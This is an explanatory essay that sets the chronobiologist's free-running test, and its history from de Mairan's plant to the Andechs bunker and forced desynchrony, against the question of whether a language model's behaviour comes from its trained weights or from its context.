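# Can the free-running test from chronobiology show that a language model's behaviour comes from internal dispositions?

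## The free-running test and the question it raises for language models

Chronobiology is the study of timing in living things. Many plants open and close their leaves, animals sleep and wake, and human body temperature rises and falls in cycles of about a day. The organism may generate such a cycle itself, or its surroundings may impose it, since light and warmth also follow a 24-hour cycle. To find out which, chronobiologists keep the organism somewhere without daily signals and watch whether the cycle continues. If it does, and the usual checks hold, they call the rhythm endogenous, meaning that the organism generates it internally. A rhythm that continues without daily signals is called free-running, and the procedure is called the free-running test.

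People who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar question. When a model is courteous, cautious, or quick to agree with the user, does that behaviour come from the model itself or from something in the text it received? Taking the text away, as biologists take light away from a plant, seems like an obvious way to find out. How far the comparison holds depends on what the test establishes in biology and on how a language model works.

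### De Mairan's plant

In 1729, the botanist Jean Marchant presented to the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris a short report of observations by his colleague, the astronomer Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan. They concerned the sensitive plant, whose leaves fold when touched and also fold by themselves towards sunset. De Mairan had shut a plant away in a dark place. According to Klarsfeld's (2013) line-by-line reading of the French text in *Aux aurores de la chronobiologie*, the leaves still opened during the day and closed in the evening for the whole night, only a little less markedly than in the open. De Mairan did this at the end of summer and repeated it.

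Much else about the experiment is uncertain. Botanists usually take the plant to be *Mimosa pudica*, but nobody can be sure because de Mairan wrote before Linnaeus published his system of names. UC San Diego's *An Introduction to Chronobiology Part I* places the plant in a cupboard, a detail missing from the 1729 text. The text also doesn't record whether the room's temperature was constant. Klarsfeld considers this potentially the most awkward criticism, because a daily swing of one or two degrees is enough to synchronise the rhythms of most species. In 1758 Henri-Louis Duhamel du Monceau addressed the objection by moving sensitive plants into a deep, dark wine cellar with a stable temperature, where the leaves continued to open and close.

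De Mairan thought that the plant sensed the Sun without seeing it, and the history chapter *Rhythmic Phenomena, Mechanical Philosophy, and Vitalism in Enlightenment Biological Science* (2022) finds no indication that he considered an internal cause. He also missed that the plant's own cycle differs from 24 hours. According to the Society for Research on Biological Rhythms (SRBR), the Swiss botanist Augustin Pyramus de Candolle measured it in 1832 at 22.5 hours. Such a plant opens an hour and a half earlier each day, and after eight days it opens at around the hour when it used to close. A hidden signal from the Earth's rotation should have kept the cycle at 24 hours, so the drift is better evidence of an internal clock than the rhythm's persistence alone, though some researchers went on looking for hidden signals until the 1970s.

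In 1757 the English naturalist John Hill reached the opposite conclusion, that light alone moved the leaves. He put a plant in a bookcase with opaque doors, facing a window, and opened and closed the doors at different times of day. Whenever he shut out the light, he later found the leaves in their night position, and whenever he let it in, they soon took up their day position. His observation and de Mairan's are compatible, because an organism can have a clock and also react directly to light. Chronobiologists use the term masking for a direct effect of the environment on behaviour, which can hide or imitate the clock's output. If Hill had left the doors shut for a week and kept a record, he might have seen what de Mairan saw.

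### The vocabulary of clocks

A time cue, or zeitgeber (German for "time-giver"), is an external cycle that can set the timing of a biological clock. The cycle of light and darkness is the strongest time cue for most organisms, and temperature is another. *Clocks at a snail pace* (Salvador and Tomotani, 2024), a review of rhythms in land snails and slugs, states in its glossary that time cues fix a rhythm's period (the length of one cycle) and phase (the point the cycle has reached at a given moment) but do not create the rhythm.

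In constant conditions, the researcher removes every known time cue or holds it steady, typically by keeping the animal in continuous darkness at one temperature. If the rhythm continues at the organism's own pace, it is called a free run, and the length of one cycle is the free-running period. The textbook chapter *Chapter 2. INVESTIGATION* gives the example of a mouse with a period of about 23.7 hours in constant darkness, so it starts its nightly activity about 18 minutes earlier each day. The human average is about 24.2 hours, according to UC San Diego's *Introduction to Chronobiology Part III*, though it varies from person to person.

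In entrainment, a time cue sets the period and phase of an internal clock. A traveller who flies from London to Tokyo arrives with this clock on London time, and over the following days the local cycle of light and dark shifts it to Tokyo time.

Persistence is only one of the requirements for calling a daily rhythm circadian, a word built from the Latin for "about a day". Rijo-Ferreira, Takahashi and Figueiredo (2017), in *Circadian rhythms in parasites*, set out the usual three:

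- The rhythm persists without environmental cues, with a period within about two hours of 24.
- It can be entrained, so that its period and phase readjust when cues return or change.
- It shows temperature compensation, meaning that the period stays close to 24 hours at different temperatures within the organism's normal range.

Temperature compensation is the surprising item on the list, because warming by 10°C roughly doubles the speed of most chemical reactions. Yet Rijo-Ferreira and colleagues describe experiments in which cultured connective-tissue cells kept the same period at 34, 37 and 40°C.

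Vitaterna, Takahashi and Turek (2001), in *Overview of Circadian Rhythms*, write that strictly speaking nobody should call a daily rhythm circadian until it has persisted in constant conditions, but that for practical purposes the distinction hardly matters, because almost all daily rhythms pass. A biologist who calls a daily rhythm circadian without running the test is therefore usually right. There is no comparable record for the behaviour of language models.

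### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again. A long answer is this one step many hundreds of times over. In symbols, each step computes

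p(next token | context; weights)

and the two terms after the bar are the two places where an explanation of the model's behaviour can look.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that define its computation. Developers set them in training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example conversations, ratings of answers and automatically graded tasks, until the model behaves as an assistant. The model behaves very differently after each stage. In *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, a set of informal notes on the web forum LessWrong, a base model produced no structured output from empty or one-token prompts in about 20 tries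 per condition. Language with recognisable roles appeared consistently only after the prompt included a minimal instruction.

Once training ends, the weights stay as they are. Answering a question does not alter them, and each new call to the model, meaning each request that software sends it, starts from the same numbers. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, software has usually stored some text and put it back in front of the model. (Developers do replace models with newer versions, sometimes under an unchanged product name, so the constancy holds for a version and not for a brand.)

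The context is all the text that a model is conditioned on when it produces its next token. It includes a good deal that the user never typed, so it is not empty even when a user sends a chatbot a blank message. Most products begin the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the company deploying the model, which users normally do not see. A chat template then wraps each message in a fixed pattern of special markers to show whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. The context also includes the model's own answer so far.

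Another setting, the sampling temperature, controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, it picks less probable ones more often, so two identical requests can get different answers. Sampling temperature is unrelated to heat or to temperature compensation in biological clocks.

### Dispositions and cues

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A cue for a language model is a feature of the context that changes the model's behaviour. Suppose two neighbours both get up at six. One does so even on holiday, with no alarm and the curtains drawn. The other gets up because a rubbish lorry on the street wakes him, and he would sleep until eight anywhere else. Someone who only watched them at home could not tell which one was disposed to wake early without the noise.

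*Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars* (Levinson and Agostino, 2025) provides an unusually clear example of language-model behaviour with an outside source. The study generated system prompts from periodic functions to give models simulated menstrual and circadian cycles. Any rhythm in the models' answers therefore originates in the software that writes the prompts. With a single unchanging prompt, a model would have no cycle to follow, so this set-up is the reverse of a free run. If the same model apologised before correcting a user on every simulated day of the month, and also with no system prompt, that habit would be a reasonable candidate for a disposition.

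A disposition still needs the right circumstances to produce behaviour. The apologetic model apologises only when there is something to correct, and every output depends on the context as well as the weights. Attributing a behaviour to a disposition in the weights means claiming that it would recur across many contexts, wherever its circumstances arose, whatever else the text contained.

The practical reason to ask what produces a model's behaviour is to predict whether that behaviour will continue after testing. Before a model goes on sale, its developer and sometimes outside evaluators test it with their own system prompts, question formats and sampling settings. Their results carry over to ordinary use only if whatever produced them is also present there. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with fraud. If post-training instilled the refusals and they hold up under any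 system prompt, the public will probably get the same refusals. If one sentence in the evaluator's system prompt produced them, nobody has tested how the model will behave for a company that writes its own prompt. The cue could also be something the evaluator didn't recognise as one, such as the blunt wording of all 100 requests.

Cue-driven behaviour can still be reliable. If a chat template is part of every conversation, behaviour that depends on it is as predictable in those conversations as behaviour that comes from a disposition. A test can also miss a real disposition if it never includes the circumstances that bring it out.

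Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published work that applies the free-running criterion to language models under that name. Researchers have done similar work by giving models nearly empty prompts, running them on their own output, varying prompts systematically, following deployed systems over time, and intervening on models' internal computations. For instance, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes 18 runs in which agents (language models that software calls repeatedly with a stored memory) had no task from outside.

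The closest match to a chronobiologist's free run comes from a much smaller kind of network. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a program to watch a video one frame at a time and mark a fixed interval, in their main example every fourth frame. The program earned a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missed mark. After training, the activity of most units in the layer that carries information from one frame to the next rose and fell once every four frames. When they replaced the video with a blank one, both the oscillation and the performance persisted. They compare this result, as a hypothesis, with the evolution of circadian rhythms.

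They also trained a version in which a red frame signalled the start of the task. Strong oscillations at about the right frequency appeared only after the red frame. The frame triggered them, but nothing in it specifies an interval of four, so the interval came from the trained network.

The blank video removed everything the agent could see, but it kept the regular arrival of frames, which the agent was counting. One frame still arrived per step, and each advanced the network by exactly one step.

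## What persistence in constant conditions proves in biology

### From persistence to an internal clock

Until the 1970s, biologists could not look inside a biological clock. According to the history *Endocrine Control Mechanisms and Modeling Rhythmic Behaviors* (2022), they treated it as a black box, changing its inputs, recording its outputs, and drawing conclusions about the mechanism from the relation between the two. In one standard experiment, they entrained an organism to a regular cycle of light and dark and then left it in continuous light or darkness.

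The German physiologist Jürgen Aschoff (1965), in *Circadian Rhythms in Man*, described an experiment with caged chaffinches. In a cycle of 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, the birds hopped about only while the lights were on. In constant light they still alternated between activity and rest. One bird, kept in a very dim 1.8 lux, became active at about 5 a.m. each day, with a period close to but not exactly 24 hours. Another, kept in 120 lux, roughly the light of a living room in the evening, started two hours earlier each day, so its period was 22 hours.

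The hopping stayed rhythmic in constant light, so the cycle of light and dark cannot have been driving it. Another daily cue could still have driven it, such as a slight change in temperature, the keeper's footsteps or air pressure. An experimenter can eliminate such cues one at a time but can never be sure they have thought of them all.

The period gets round this difficulty, as it did with de Candolle's plant, because a hidden daily cue would hold the rhythm at 24 hours. Suppose a bird first hops at clock time t₀ on the day the lights become constant. If a hidden daily cue drives the hopping, the bird will start at t₀ on every later day. If it has its own clock with period τ, then after n cycles it will start at

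t₀ + n(τ − 24).

A bird with a 22-hour period (τ = 22) starts its activity twelve hours early after six cycles and a full 24 hours early after twelve. Either an internal clock or an overlooked cue could produce persistence, so persistence favours the clock only to the extent that the experimenter has excluded outside cues. A 22-hour period is hard to explain with an overlooked cue, even in a poorly controlled experiment. Vitaterna and colleagues use the same reasoning against the suggestion that geomagnetic cues sustain the rhythms. Aschoff wrote that persistence and the non-24-hour period together "allow only one plausible explanation", a self-sustained oscillation inside the organism.

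### Frank Brown's hidden cues

Frank A. Brown Jr., a biologist at Northwestern University, was the best-known opponent of that conclusion. In 1955, however, he and two colleagues had published *Proof for an Endogenous Component in Persistent Solar and Lunar Rhythmicity*. Four years later, in *Exogenous Timing of Rat Spontaneous Activity Periods*, Brown and Terracini (1959) looked outside the rats for what timed their activity. Brown came to hold that a laboratory with steady light and temperature is not constant, because air pressure, magnetism and radiation still vary with the Earth's rotation and organisms can sense them.

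Brown's evidence consisted largely of correlations. Brown, Webb and Macey reviewed their laboratories' results from March 1954 to June 1955. Earlier work had linked the opening of oysters and quahogs (a kind of clam) to barometric pressure, and the records suggested that the opening changed more than a day before the pressure did. Brown and colleagues considered the statistical evidence for such anticipation conclusive across many kinds of plants and animals. But an oyster can't respond to a pressure change that hasn't happened yet, so either the oysters and the weather both depended on a third factor, or the method of analysis produced the pattern.

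In 1957 the American ecologist LaMont Cole showed that methods like those then used in rhythm research could produce a daily rhythm from random numbers. In *Biological Clock of the Unicorn*, a short paper in *Science*, he applied them to random numbers that he treated as a unicorn's physiological readings.

Ordinary averaging can make random readings look like a daily rhythm. If a researcher averages many days of readings hour by hour, the resulting curve will have a highest and a lowest point even if the readings are pure noise, but it will be too jagged to look like a rhythm. Many researchers then smoothed the curve with a sliding average, replacing each hourly value with the mean of the hours around it. Brown's group used averages seven hours wide on some of its records. Neighbouring values in such a curve share six of their seven hourly values, so the correlation between them is 6/7,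 or about 0.86, even when the original readings are uncorrelated. The smoothed curve therefore rises and falls gradually, and over 24 hours it tends to form one or two broad humps.

Cole's result means that a smoothed curve is evidence of a rhythm only if it is larger or more regular than the curves that the same processing produces from random numbers. Brown's animals may still have had the rhythms he reported. Researchers on body clocks still face this kind of problem. *How to show that unicorn milk is a chronobiotic* uses simulated body-temperature rhythms to demonstrate another error. People whose rhythm is unusually late on one measurement will tend to be closer to average on the next, so a researcher who gives them unicorn milk in between will appear to have shifted their clocks. Aschoff's finches are fairly safe from both errors, because if a bird becomes active two hours earlier every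 day, the drift is visible in the raw record.

Brown explained the drift by a process he called autophasing. An organism is more sensitive to light at some times of day than at others. In constant light, Brown argued, the sensitive hours act like a daily flash of light that moves the rhythm by the same amount each time. A hidden 24-hour cue combined with a daily shift of two hours would then look like a 22-hour clock. The idea is coherent, so an odd period does not strictly disprove a hidden cue. But it requires Brown to concede that the size of the daily shift, and therefore the period, depends on the organism.

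Other researchers tried to remove the Earth's rotation itself. Karl Hamner of the University of California, Los Angeles, went to the South Pole in the southern summer of 1960–61, and Hamner, Finn and colleagues (1962) published the work in *Nature* as *The Biological Clock at the South Pole*. The station history *Gardening and Biology at Pole* lists the passengers as bean plants, cockleburs, 19 hamsters, 50 cockroaches, fruit flies and a bread mould, together with clock-driven turntables. According to Swartz, in *Hamster races at Mid-Winter Night*, a note from that winter at the station, the turntables could double the Earth's rotation or exactly cancel it, and Hamner found no effect of rotation on the organisms. (Three of the hamsters survived to midwinter, when the station staff raced them.)

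The turntable experiments did not rule out every external cue Brown could propose. A table that cancels the Earth's rotation keeps an organism facing the same way in space, but turns it once a day relative to the Earth's magnetic field. Turntables also have no effect on cues without a direction, such as air pressure.

An organism in orbit is much further from the daily cycles at the Earth's surface. In 1984 Frank Sulzman and colleagues reported in *Science* on the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, which they had sent up on space shuttle flight STS-9. As the mould grows along a glass tube in constant conditions, it lays down a band of spores about every 22 hours. It continued to do so in space, but Ferraro (1987) reports in *Characterization of Neurospora Circadian Rhythms in Space* that the period was longer than on the ground, the bands were fainter, and the rhythm died out in a quarter of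 the tubes. Someone who agreed with Brown could have attributed these changes to missing cues.

Events on the seventh day make that unlikely. The crew exposed the tubes to light while marking how far the mould had grown, and a strong rhythm returned in every tube and lasted for the rest of the flight. The geophysical cues were still absent, and one exposure to light carries no information about the length of a day. Ferraro suspected that the launch had weakened the rhythm. Back on the ground, ten minutes in a centrifuge at three times normal gravity weakened it in the same way, and a brief pulse of light 36 hours later removed the effect. His explanation fits the longer period less well, because a launch lasts minutes and lengthening the period in the centrifuge took more than a week of exposure.

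### The bunker at Andechs

Aschoff wanted to know whether people have a free-running clock too. After trials in a disused underground operating room, his institute built a bunker at Andechs in Bavaria, where he and the physicist Rütger Wever kept volunteers without clocks, daylight or company. Between 1964 and 1989, 447 volunteers took part in 418 studies there.

Each volunteer had a bed-sitting room with a shower and a small kitchen. Staff delivered food, letters and a daily bottle of beer through a double door at random times, so the deliveries would not become a time cue. Volunteers cooked for themselves. They agreed to eat three meals in the normal order and not to nap after lunch. They usually switched the light off when they went to bed and on when they got up. Instruments outside the room recorded their body temperature and movements.

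Aschoff was one of the first subjects. He expected a period shorter than 24 hours because of his work on animals. When his colleagues let him out on the tenth day, he was surprised to learn that he had last woken at three in the afternoon. His period had been about 25.0 hours. Another man, whose period was 25.9 hours, went through 18 sleep-wake cycles and came out a day and a half behind the calendar. Only four of the first 26 subjects had periods shorter than 24 hours. Later studies in the bunker had similar results, and for decades researchers put the natural human day at about 25 hours.

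The volunteers did have internal clocks, but letting them control the lamp made those clocks appear slower than they were. Light delays a person's clock early in the body's night and advances it late in the night. Volunteers who choose their own bedtime tend to stay up with the lamp on during the hours when light delays the clock, then sleep in the dark through the hours when light would advance it. The delays therefore outweigh the advances, and the clock falls a little further behind each cycle. The volunteers were giving themselves a time cue whose timing depended on their own clocks, even though no cue came from outside the bunker.

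In 1965, Aschoff had already named three possible reasons for the long periods: dim light, monotony, and feedback between the subject's activity and the lamp. His evidence for feedback came from birds. When a bird turned on a bright light by starting to hop and turned it off by resting, its period became longer than in either constant dim or constant bright light. He thought he needed more data before deciding.

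*Stability, precision, and near-24-hour period of the human circadian pacemaker* (Czeisler, Duffy and colleagues, 1999) describes a study of 11 young men and 13 older people who each spent about a month in rooms without time cues, under very dim light and on a timetable they did not choose. The average period of their body clocks was 24.18 hours in both groups, and almost nine in ten subjects fell between 24.00 and 24.35 hours. Many experts had believed that older people wake early because the clock speeds up with age. Czeisler told the Harvard Gazette (1999) that his group had not expected the young and the old to have the same period.

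Two of the men also went through a classical free run, in which they controlled the lamps themselves. One man's period was 24.3 hours on the timetable and 25.1 hours in the free run, and the other's went from about 24.3 to 25.0. This is a small sample, but Czeisler and colleagues also cited simulations in which this feedback from ordinary room light lengthens the apparent period by more than 0.7 hours, most of the gap between the old figure and the new one. The bunker studies were therefore right that the rhythm is endogenous, but they overestimated its period by nearly an hour.

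### Masking and two ways to deal with it

Even when the light is controlled, researchers have to infer the state of the clock from something they can measure, often body temperature. Temperature falls when people lie down and sleep and rises when they move about, so a person with no clock who went to bed every 24 hours would still have a 24-hour temperature cycle. This effect, called masking, distorts the measurement without changing the clock, unlike the lamps in the bunker, which shifted the clock itself.

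In a constant routine, the researcher holds the sources of masking steady. The subject stays awake for a day or more, half-reclining in bed in dim light, and eats small identical snacks at regular intervals. Posture, sleep and meals then cannot produce a daily cycle in temperature or in the hormone melatonin, so any cycle that remains is much better evidence of the clock. But people can't stay awake for long, and their growing tiredness is a change in conditions, so the method is best for finding the clock's phase on a particular day. Czeisler's group used it before and after the main part of most of its experiments.

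For the main part they used forced desynchrony, in which the subject sleeps and wakes on a timetable the body clock cannot follow. The idea goes back to 1938, when the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman moved into a cave with a younger colleague, Bruce Richardson. The Scientist's *Cave Dwellers, 1938* describes their 28-hour days, with nine hours of sleep, ten of work and nine of rest. Richardson felt he had adapted after a week, but Kleitman kept getting tired every 24 hours, at 10 p.m.

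Czeisler's subjects also lived 28-hour days, so they went to bed four hours later each time. Six such days last exactly as long as seven ordinary ones. Over that week, sleep, meals and lamplight fall at every part of the clock's cycle about equally often, and the delays and advances from light roughly cancel. The analysis then separates masking from the clock. In simplified form, it fits the temperature record with two waves at once:

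temperature(t) = average + A·cos(2πt/28 + a) + B·cos(2πt/τ + b) + noise.

Here t is the time in hours, A and B are the sizes of the waves, and a and b are their phases. The 28-hour wave accounts for the direct effects of sleeping and waking. The other wave represents the clock's rhythm, and the researcher looks for the value of τ that fits best.

If the schedule were still influencing the clock, changing the schedule should change the clock's period. One subject did the experiment with both 20-hour and 28-hour days, and his period was 24.29 hours on the first and 24.28 on the second. But an unusual schedule doesn't reveal the clock's own period if daylight gets in. Czeisler and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people followed a 27-hour schedule without protection from the natural day. Their temperature rhythm stayed at 24.0 hours, the same period as the cycle of daylight.

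### No constant condition is neutral

Aschoff's two finches were both in constant conditions, yet their periods differed by almost two hours. Individual birds vary, so he also moved a single finch from one light level to another. In constant light of 0.4 lux its period was longer than 24 hours, and in 120 lux it was shorter. Experiments on many species led him to a general rule that brighter constant light shortens the period of animals active by day and lengthens it in animals active by night. Biologists have since found exceptions, several among insects.

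Aschoff looked for the same effect in people. When he raised the light in the bunker from 40 to 200 lux, one subject's rhythms shortened by 0.7 to 1.0 hours. Another subject's rhythms lengthened by a similar amount when he lowered the light from 1,500 to 50 lux. He admitted that a few of his results were inconclusive and one contradicted the rule. Bunker subjects also usually switched their own lamps on and off, which makes the human results much weaker evidence than the results from birds.

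So constant light removes the daily signal but still affects the clock. Darkness is no exception, since it is the lowest light level. The rhythm is still evidence for a clock, because it persisted at each of these light levels, and none of them contained a 22-hour signal. But a free-running period describes an organism in particular conditions. It makes little sense to ask for a finch's true period without saying how bright the room is, and an experimenter who reports a period has to report the conditions with it.

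### Clocks that fail the test

Some constant conditions abolish the rhythm. Light resets a fruit fly's clock through cryptochrome, a light-sensitive protein. Constant bright light resets the clock continuously, and the flies lose their daily pattern of activity. Mutant flies with faulty cryptochrome keep their rhythm in the same light. An experimenter who tested only normal flies in bright light would wrongly conclude that the species has no clock.

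Reindeer are a less settled case. Scientific American's *Evolutionary Medicine* describes work from 2005 in which Stokkan and colleagues tracked reindeer by radio through the Arctic year. During the months of continuous daylight and continuous night, the animals moved and rested in bouts at almost unpredictable times. They may have no working clock in those months, or they may have one that has stopped controlling when they move. We can't tell which from records of movement alone.

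Other clocks are damped oscillators. Like a plucked guitar string, they oscillate at their own frequency but fade unless something sets them going again. After the last time cue, an organism with such a clock goes through a few cycles, each weaker than the one before. The result therefore depends on when the experimenter observes the organism, because a rhythm that is visible for the first two days may be gone by the tenth. In a quarter of the tubes of mould on the space shuttle, the rhythm faded in this way until light restarted it.

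A rhythm can also disappear from a measurement while it continues in every cell. Akman, Guerriero and colleagues (2010), in *Complementary approaches to understanding the plant circadian clock*, built a computer model of the clock in *Ostreococcus tauri*, a tiny green alga. They treated each run of the model as one cell and the average of 10,000 runs as a population. In constant light the average soon went flat, but the individual runs kept oscillating, somewhat irregularly, because random changes in the small numbers of molecules repeatedly pushed the system away from its resting point. With no common cue, the runs drifted out of step, and the peaks of some cancelled out the troughs of others in the average.

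The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If every cell follows the same smooth wave, and their phases spread out in a bell curve with standard deviation σ (in radians, with a full cycle equal to 2π), then the rhythm in the average shrinks by the factor

R = exp(−σ²/2).

A spread of six hours in a 24-hour cycle is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and leaves 29% of the original rhythm. A spread of twelve hours leaves less than 1%, even though no single cell has weakened. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring single cells or small groups. Akman and colleagues thought that about 100 cells would be few enough to reveal the effect, but the experimental data then available came from populations of at least 10,000.

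In constant darkness, by contrast, the rhythms in the model's individual runs stopped almost immediately, as did the average rhythm. One of the alga's two main clock genes needs light to be active, so darkness removes something the clock needs to run as well as the signal that sets it. If a rhythm stops when a researcher removes a cue, it may have been following the cue, or it may have come from an internal clock that needed the cue to run.

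A result for a whole animal also may not hold for its parts. Ito, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Time-Series RNA Sequencing Reveals Temperature-Specific and Temperature-Compensated Circadian Genes in Drosophila*, measured gene activity in the heads of fruit flies every four hours for two days. At 25°C, in a cycle of light and dark, 1,733 genes had a detectable daily rhythm. On the fourth and fifth days of constant darkness at the same temperature, only 234 did, and their activity varied less over the day. The flies' movement still followed a cycle of roughly 24 hours, though its two daily peaks, at dawn and dusk, had merged into one.

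Some of the genes that dropped out probably do respond directly to light, but not necessarily all of them. In others the clock's influence may have become too weak to detect in two days of samples, or the flies' rhythms may have drifted apart like those of Akman's cells, since each sample came from a bottle of 200 to 300 flies. When Ito and colleagues repeated the measurements in darkness at 18 and 29°C, only 14 genes, including *period*, a central component of the fly's clock, were rhythmic at all three temperatures.

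### Evidence from the mechanism

Seymour Benzer and his student Ronald Konopka discovered the *period* gene in 1971, after exposing flies to a chemical that causes random mutations. They found one strain with a cycle of about 19 hours, one with a cycle of about 28 hours, and one with no rhythm, and traced all three to that gene. The strains had lived in the same laboratory, under the same air pressure and magnetic field. A hidden cue therefore cannot explain why the period changes with a single gene, though it might explain why flies have a rhythm at all. Brown's autophasing could explain the result only if the gene fixed the size of the daily shift, in which case the gene would still be setting the period.

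Surgery also provided evidence, though it was ambiguous at first. In the 1940s the zoologist Hans Kalmus removed the pituitary gland from larvae of the axolotl, a salamander, and their daily rhythm no longer persisted in constant darkness. *Endocrine Control Mechanisms and Modeling Rhythmic Behaviors* treats this as part of his search for the clock. But an organ can be necessary for a rhythm that is generated elsewhere.

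Transplants can show whether tissue generates a rhythm or only passes one on. In the early 1970s researchers found that damage to the suprachiasmatic nuclei, two small clusters of cells at the base of the brain, abolished daily rhythms in rats. Grafts of the same tissue from other animals later restored some of them, but the grafts might only have allowed a rhythm from elsewhere in the host to reach its behaviour. In 1990 Martin Ralph, Michael Menaker and colleagues settled this with a mutant strain of hamster whose rhythms have a period of about 20 hours instead of the usual 24. They destroyed the nuclei in one animal and grafted in tissue from another with a different period. Normal hamsters with mutant tissue had rhythms of about 20 hours, and mutants with normal tissue had rhythms of about 24. If the graft had only passed on the host's rhythm, the host's original period would have returned.

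*Timing by rhythms* (Webb and Oates, 2015) lists later experiments in which rhythms continued without the whole animal, in slices of tissue, in single cells, and finally in a mixture of proteins. In that last experiment, in 2005, Masato Nakajima, Takao Kondo and colleagues put KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, three proteins from photosynthetic bacteria called cyanobacteria, into a test tube with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. KaiC gained and lost phosphate groups in a cycle of about 24 hours, without cells or gene activity. When the team substituted mutant forms of KaiC that change the period in living bacteria, the period in the tube changed to match. The proteins need ATP, but a steady supply of energy has no 24-hour pattern that could explain the timing of the cycle.

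Biologists can identify a clock before they know how it works. In 2021 Zheng Eelderink-Chen, Martha Merrow and colleagues reported that the activity of some genes in *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium that does not photosynthesise, rises and falls in constant darkness with a period close to 24 hours. The rhythm also entrains to cycles of light and temperature and is temperature-compensated. *Bacillus subtilis* has no Kai proteins, and the team had not yet found the clock's parts when it announced the discovery.

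## What constant conditions and persistence could mean for a language model

The team that found a daily clock in *Bacillus subtilis* had good evidence for it before they knew any of its parts. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open language model and repeat its computation, but it isn't obvious what holding its conditions constant would involve or what would have to persist.

### No output without a context

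The formula for a single token extends to a whole answer. Write c for the context at the start, w for the weights, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the output y. The probability of the output is the product of the steps:

p(y | c, w) = p(y₁ | c, w) · p(y₂ | c, y₁, w) · p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂, w) · …

A researcher who is interested in a behaviour B, such as refusing a request, adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as B and gets p(B | c, w). (The sampling temperature matters too, so assume that it stays fixed.)

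Every factor in the product contains c, so the model alone does not define p(B | w). Even when a user types nothing, the software supplies some context, if only a marker for the start of a text. Call this context c₀. An experiment with an empty prompt measures p(B | c₀, w), which is a valid measurement but describes the model's behaviour only in that context.

Averaging over many contexts gives a number that doesn't depend on any single one:

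average rate of B = Σ d(c) · p(B | c, w),

where the sum runs over contexts and d(c) is the share of cases in which context c turns up. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, build their definition of a trait in this way. They draw contexts from a distribution d, collect the model's responses, and score the pairs, for instance by the percentage of questions that the model answers truthfully. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to one value. With a different d, the same model may have a different trait. In an empty-prompt experiment, d puts all its weight on c₀.

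Biologists have a milder form of this problem, since a finch's free-running period depends on how bright the constant light is. But a finch's metabolism keeps working in a dark room, whereas a model computes nothing without text.

### Three ways to hold conditions constant

The simplest way to hold conditions constant is to send the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new call. Since c and w are the same every time, p(B | c, w) is the same on the thousandth call as on the first. Persistence is therefore guaranteed, and it doesn't show where the behaviour comes from. If the prompt tells the model to finish with a weather forecast, the model will keep producing forecasts for as long as the researcher sends that prompt. Repetition is useful for estimating the rate of the behaviour. If the true rate is 25%, a hundred calls give an estimate with a standard error of about four percentage points.

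A minimal prompt, with no topic or task, is closer to the biologist's dark room. Persistence then means that a behaviour seen elsewhere continues when the topic and the task are gone. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains an inference of this kind. The researchers trained models towards the choices that a depressed or paranoid person might make, and the trained models produced gloomy language even without a specific prompt. They concluded that the bias was intrinsic, unlike the behaviour of models that were only instructed to act the part. The conclusion is reasonable, but largely because the researchers had themselves put the bias into the weights. Someone who got gloomy text from an unfamiliar model would know much less, because the text might only be that model's usual way of continuing that particular prompt.

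In a closed-loop run, the researcher feeds the model's output back to it as the next input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, write this as

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ),

where Tₙ is the text after n rounds and P is one pass through the model. Nothing new comes in from outside, but the context changes at every step because the model keeps writing it. The volunteers in the Andechs bunker were in a similar position when they controlled their own lamps, and that feedback made their clocks look nearly an hour slower than they were. In a closed-loop run, a chance word in the second round can steer the next fifty. A topic that persists to the end may therefore reflect the weights, or only that word. Independent runs help to separate these, because accidents will take different runs to different places.

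### Why a model has no period

After a week in constant darkness, a mouse with a period of 23.7 hours starts its activity about two hours earlier in the day than it did at the beginning. Its clock runs throughout the week, whereas a language model that nobody uses for a week doesn't change, because nothing computes between calls. When a user returns to a conversation after seven days, the software sends the old transcript with the new message added, and the model's probabilities are the same as they would have been after seven seconds, unless the software also inserts the date.

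More persists within a conversation, because the model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and uses them for later tokens. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized open model, predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. In an experiment they cite, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, and a representation of the couplet's final word, "rabbit", was active before Claude had written any of the second line.

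A model has a running state while it writes, but that state depends entirely on the text and the weights. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript instead of receiving the old one. Beckmann and Butlin point out that with the same weights, the rebuilt cache is almost identical to the old one. Time passes for the model only in tokens or turns, which advance only when software calls the model again.

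The biologist's best evidence, a period unlike that of any outside cue, is therefore missing. Closed-loop runs of language models can settle into repeating cycles, but the length of a cycle need not come from the model. When Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases, the texts tended to alternate between two forms. They connect this with the task, since any text is an acceptable paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so a model can always return to the earlier text. The two-step cycle also survived when they switched between four models during a run, so it can't be specific to one of them.

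### What could replace the period

A substitute for the finch's 22-hour period would have to be a feature of the behaviour that the context couldn't have supplied.

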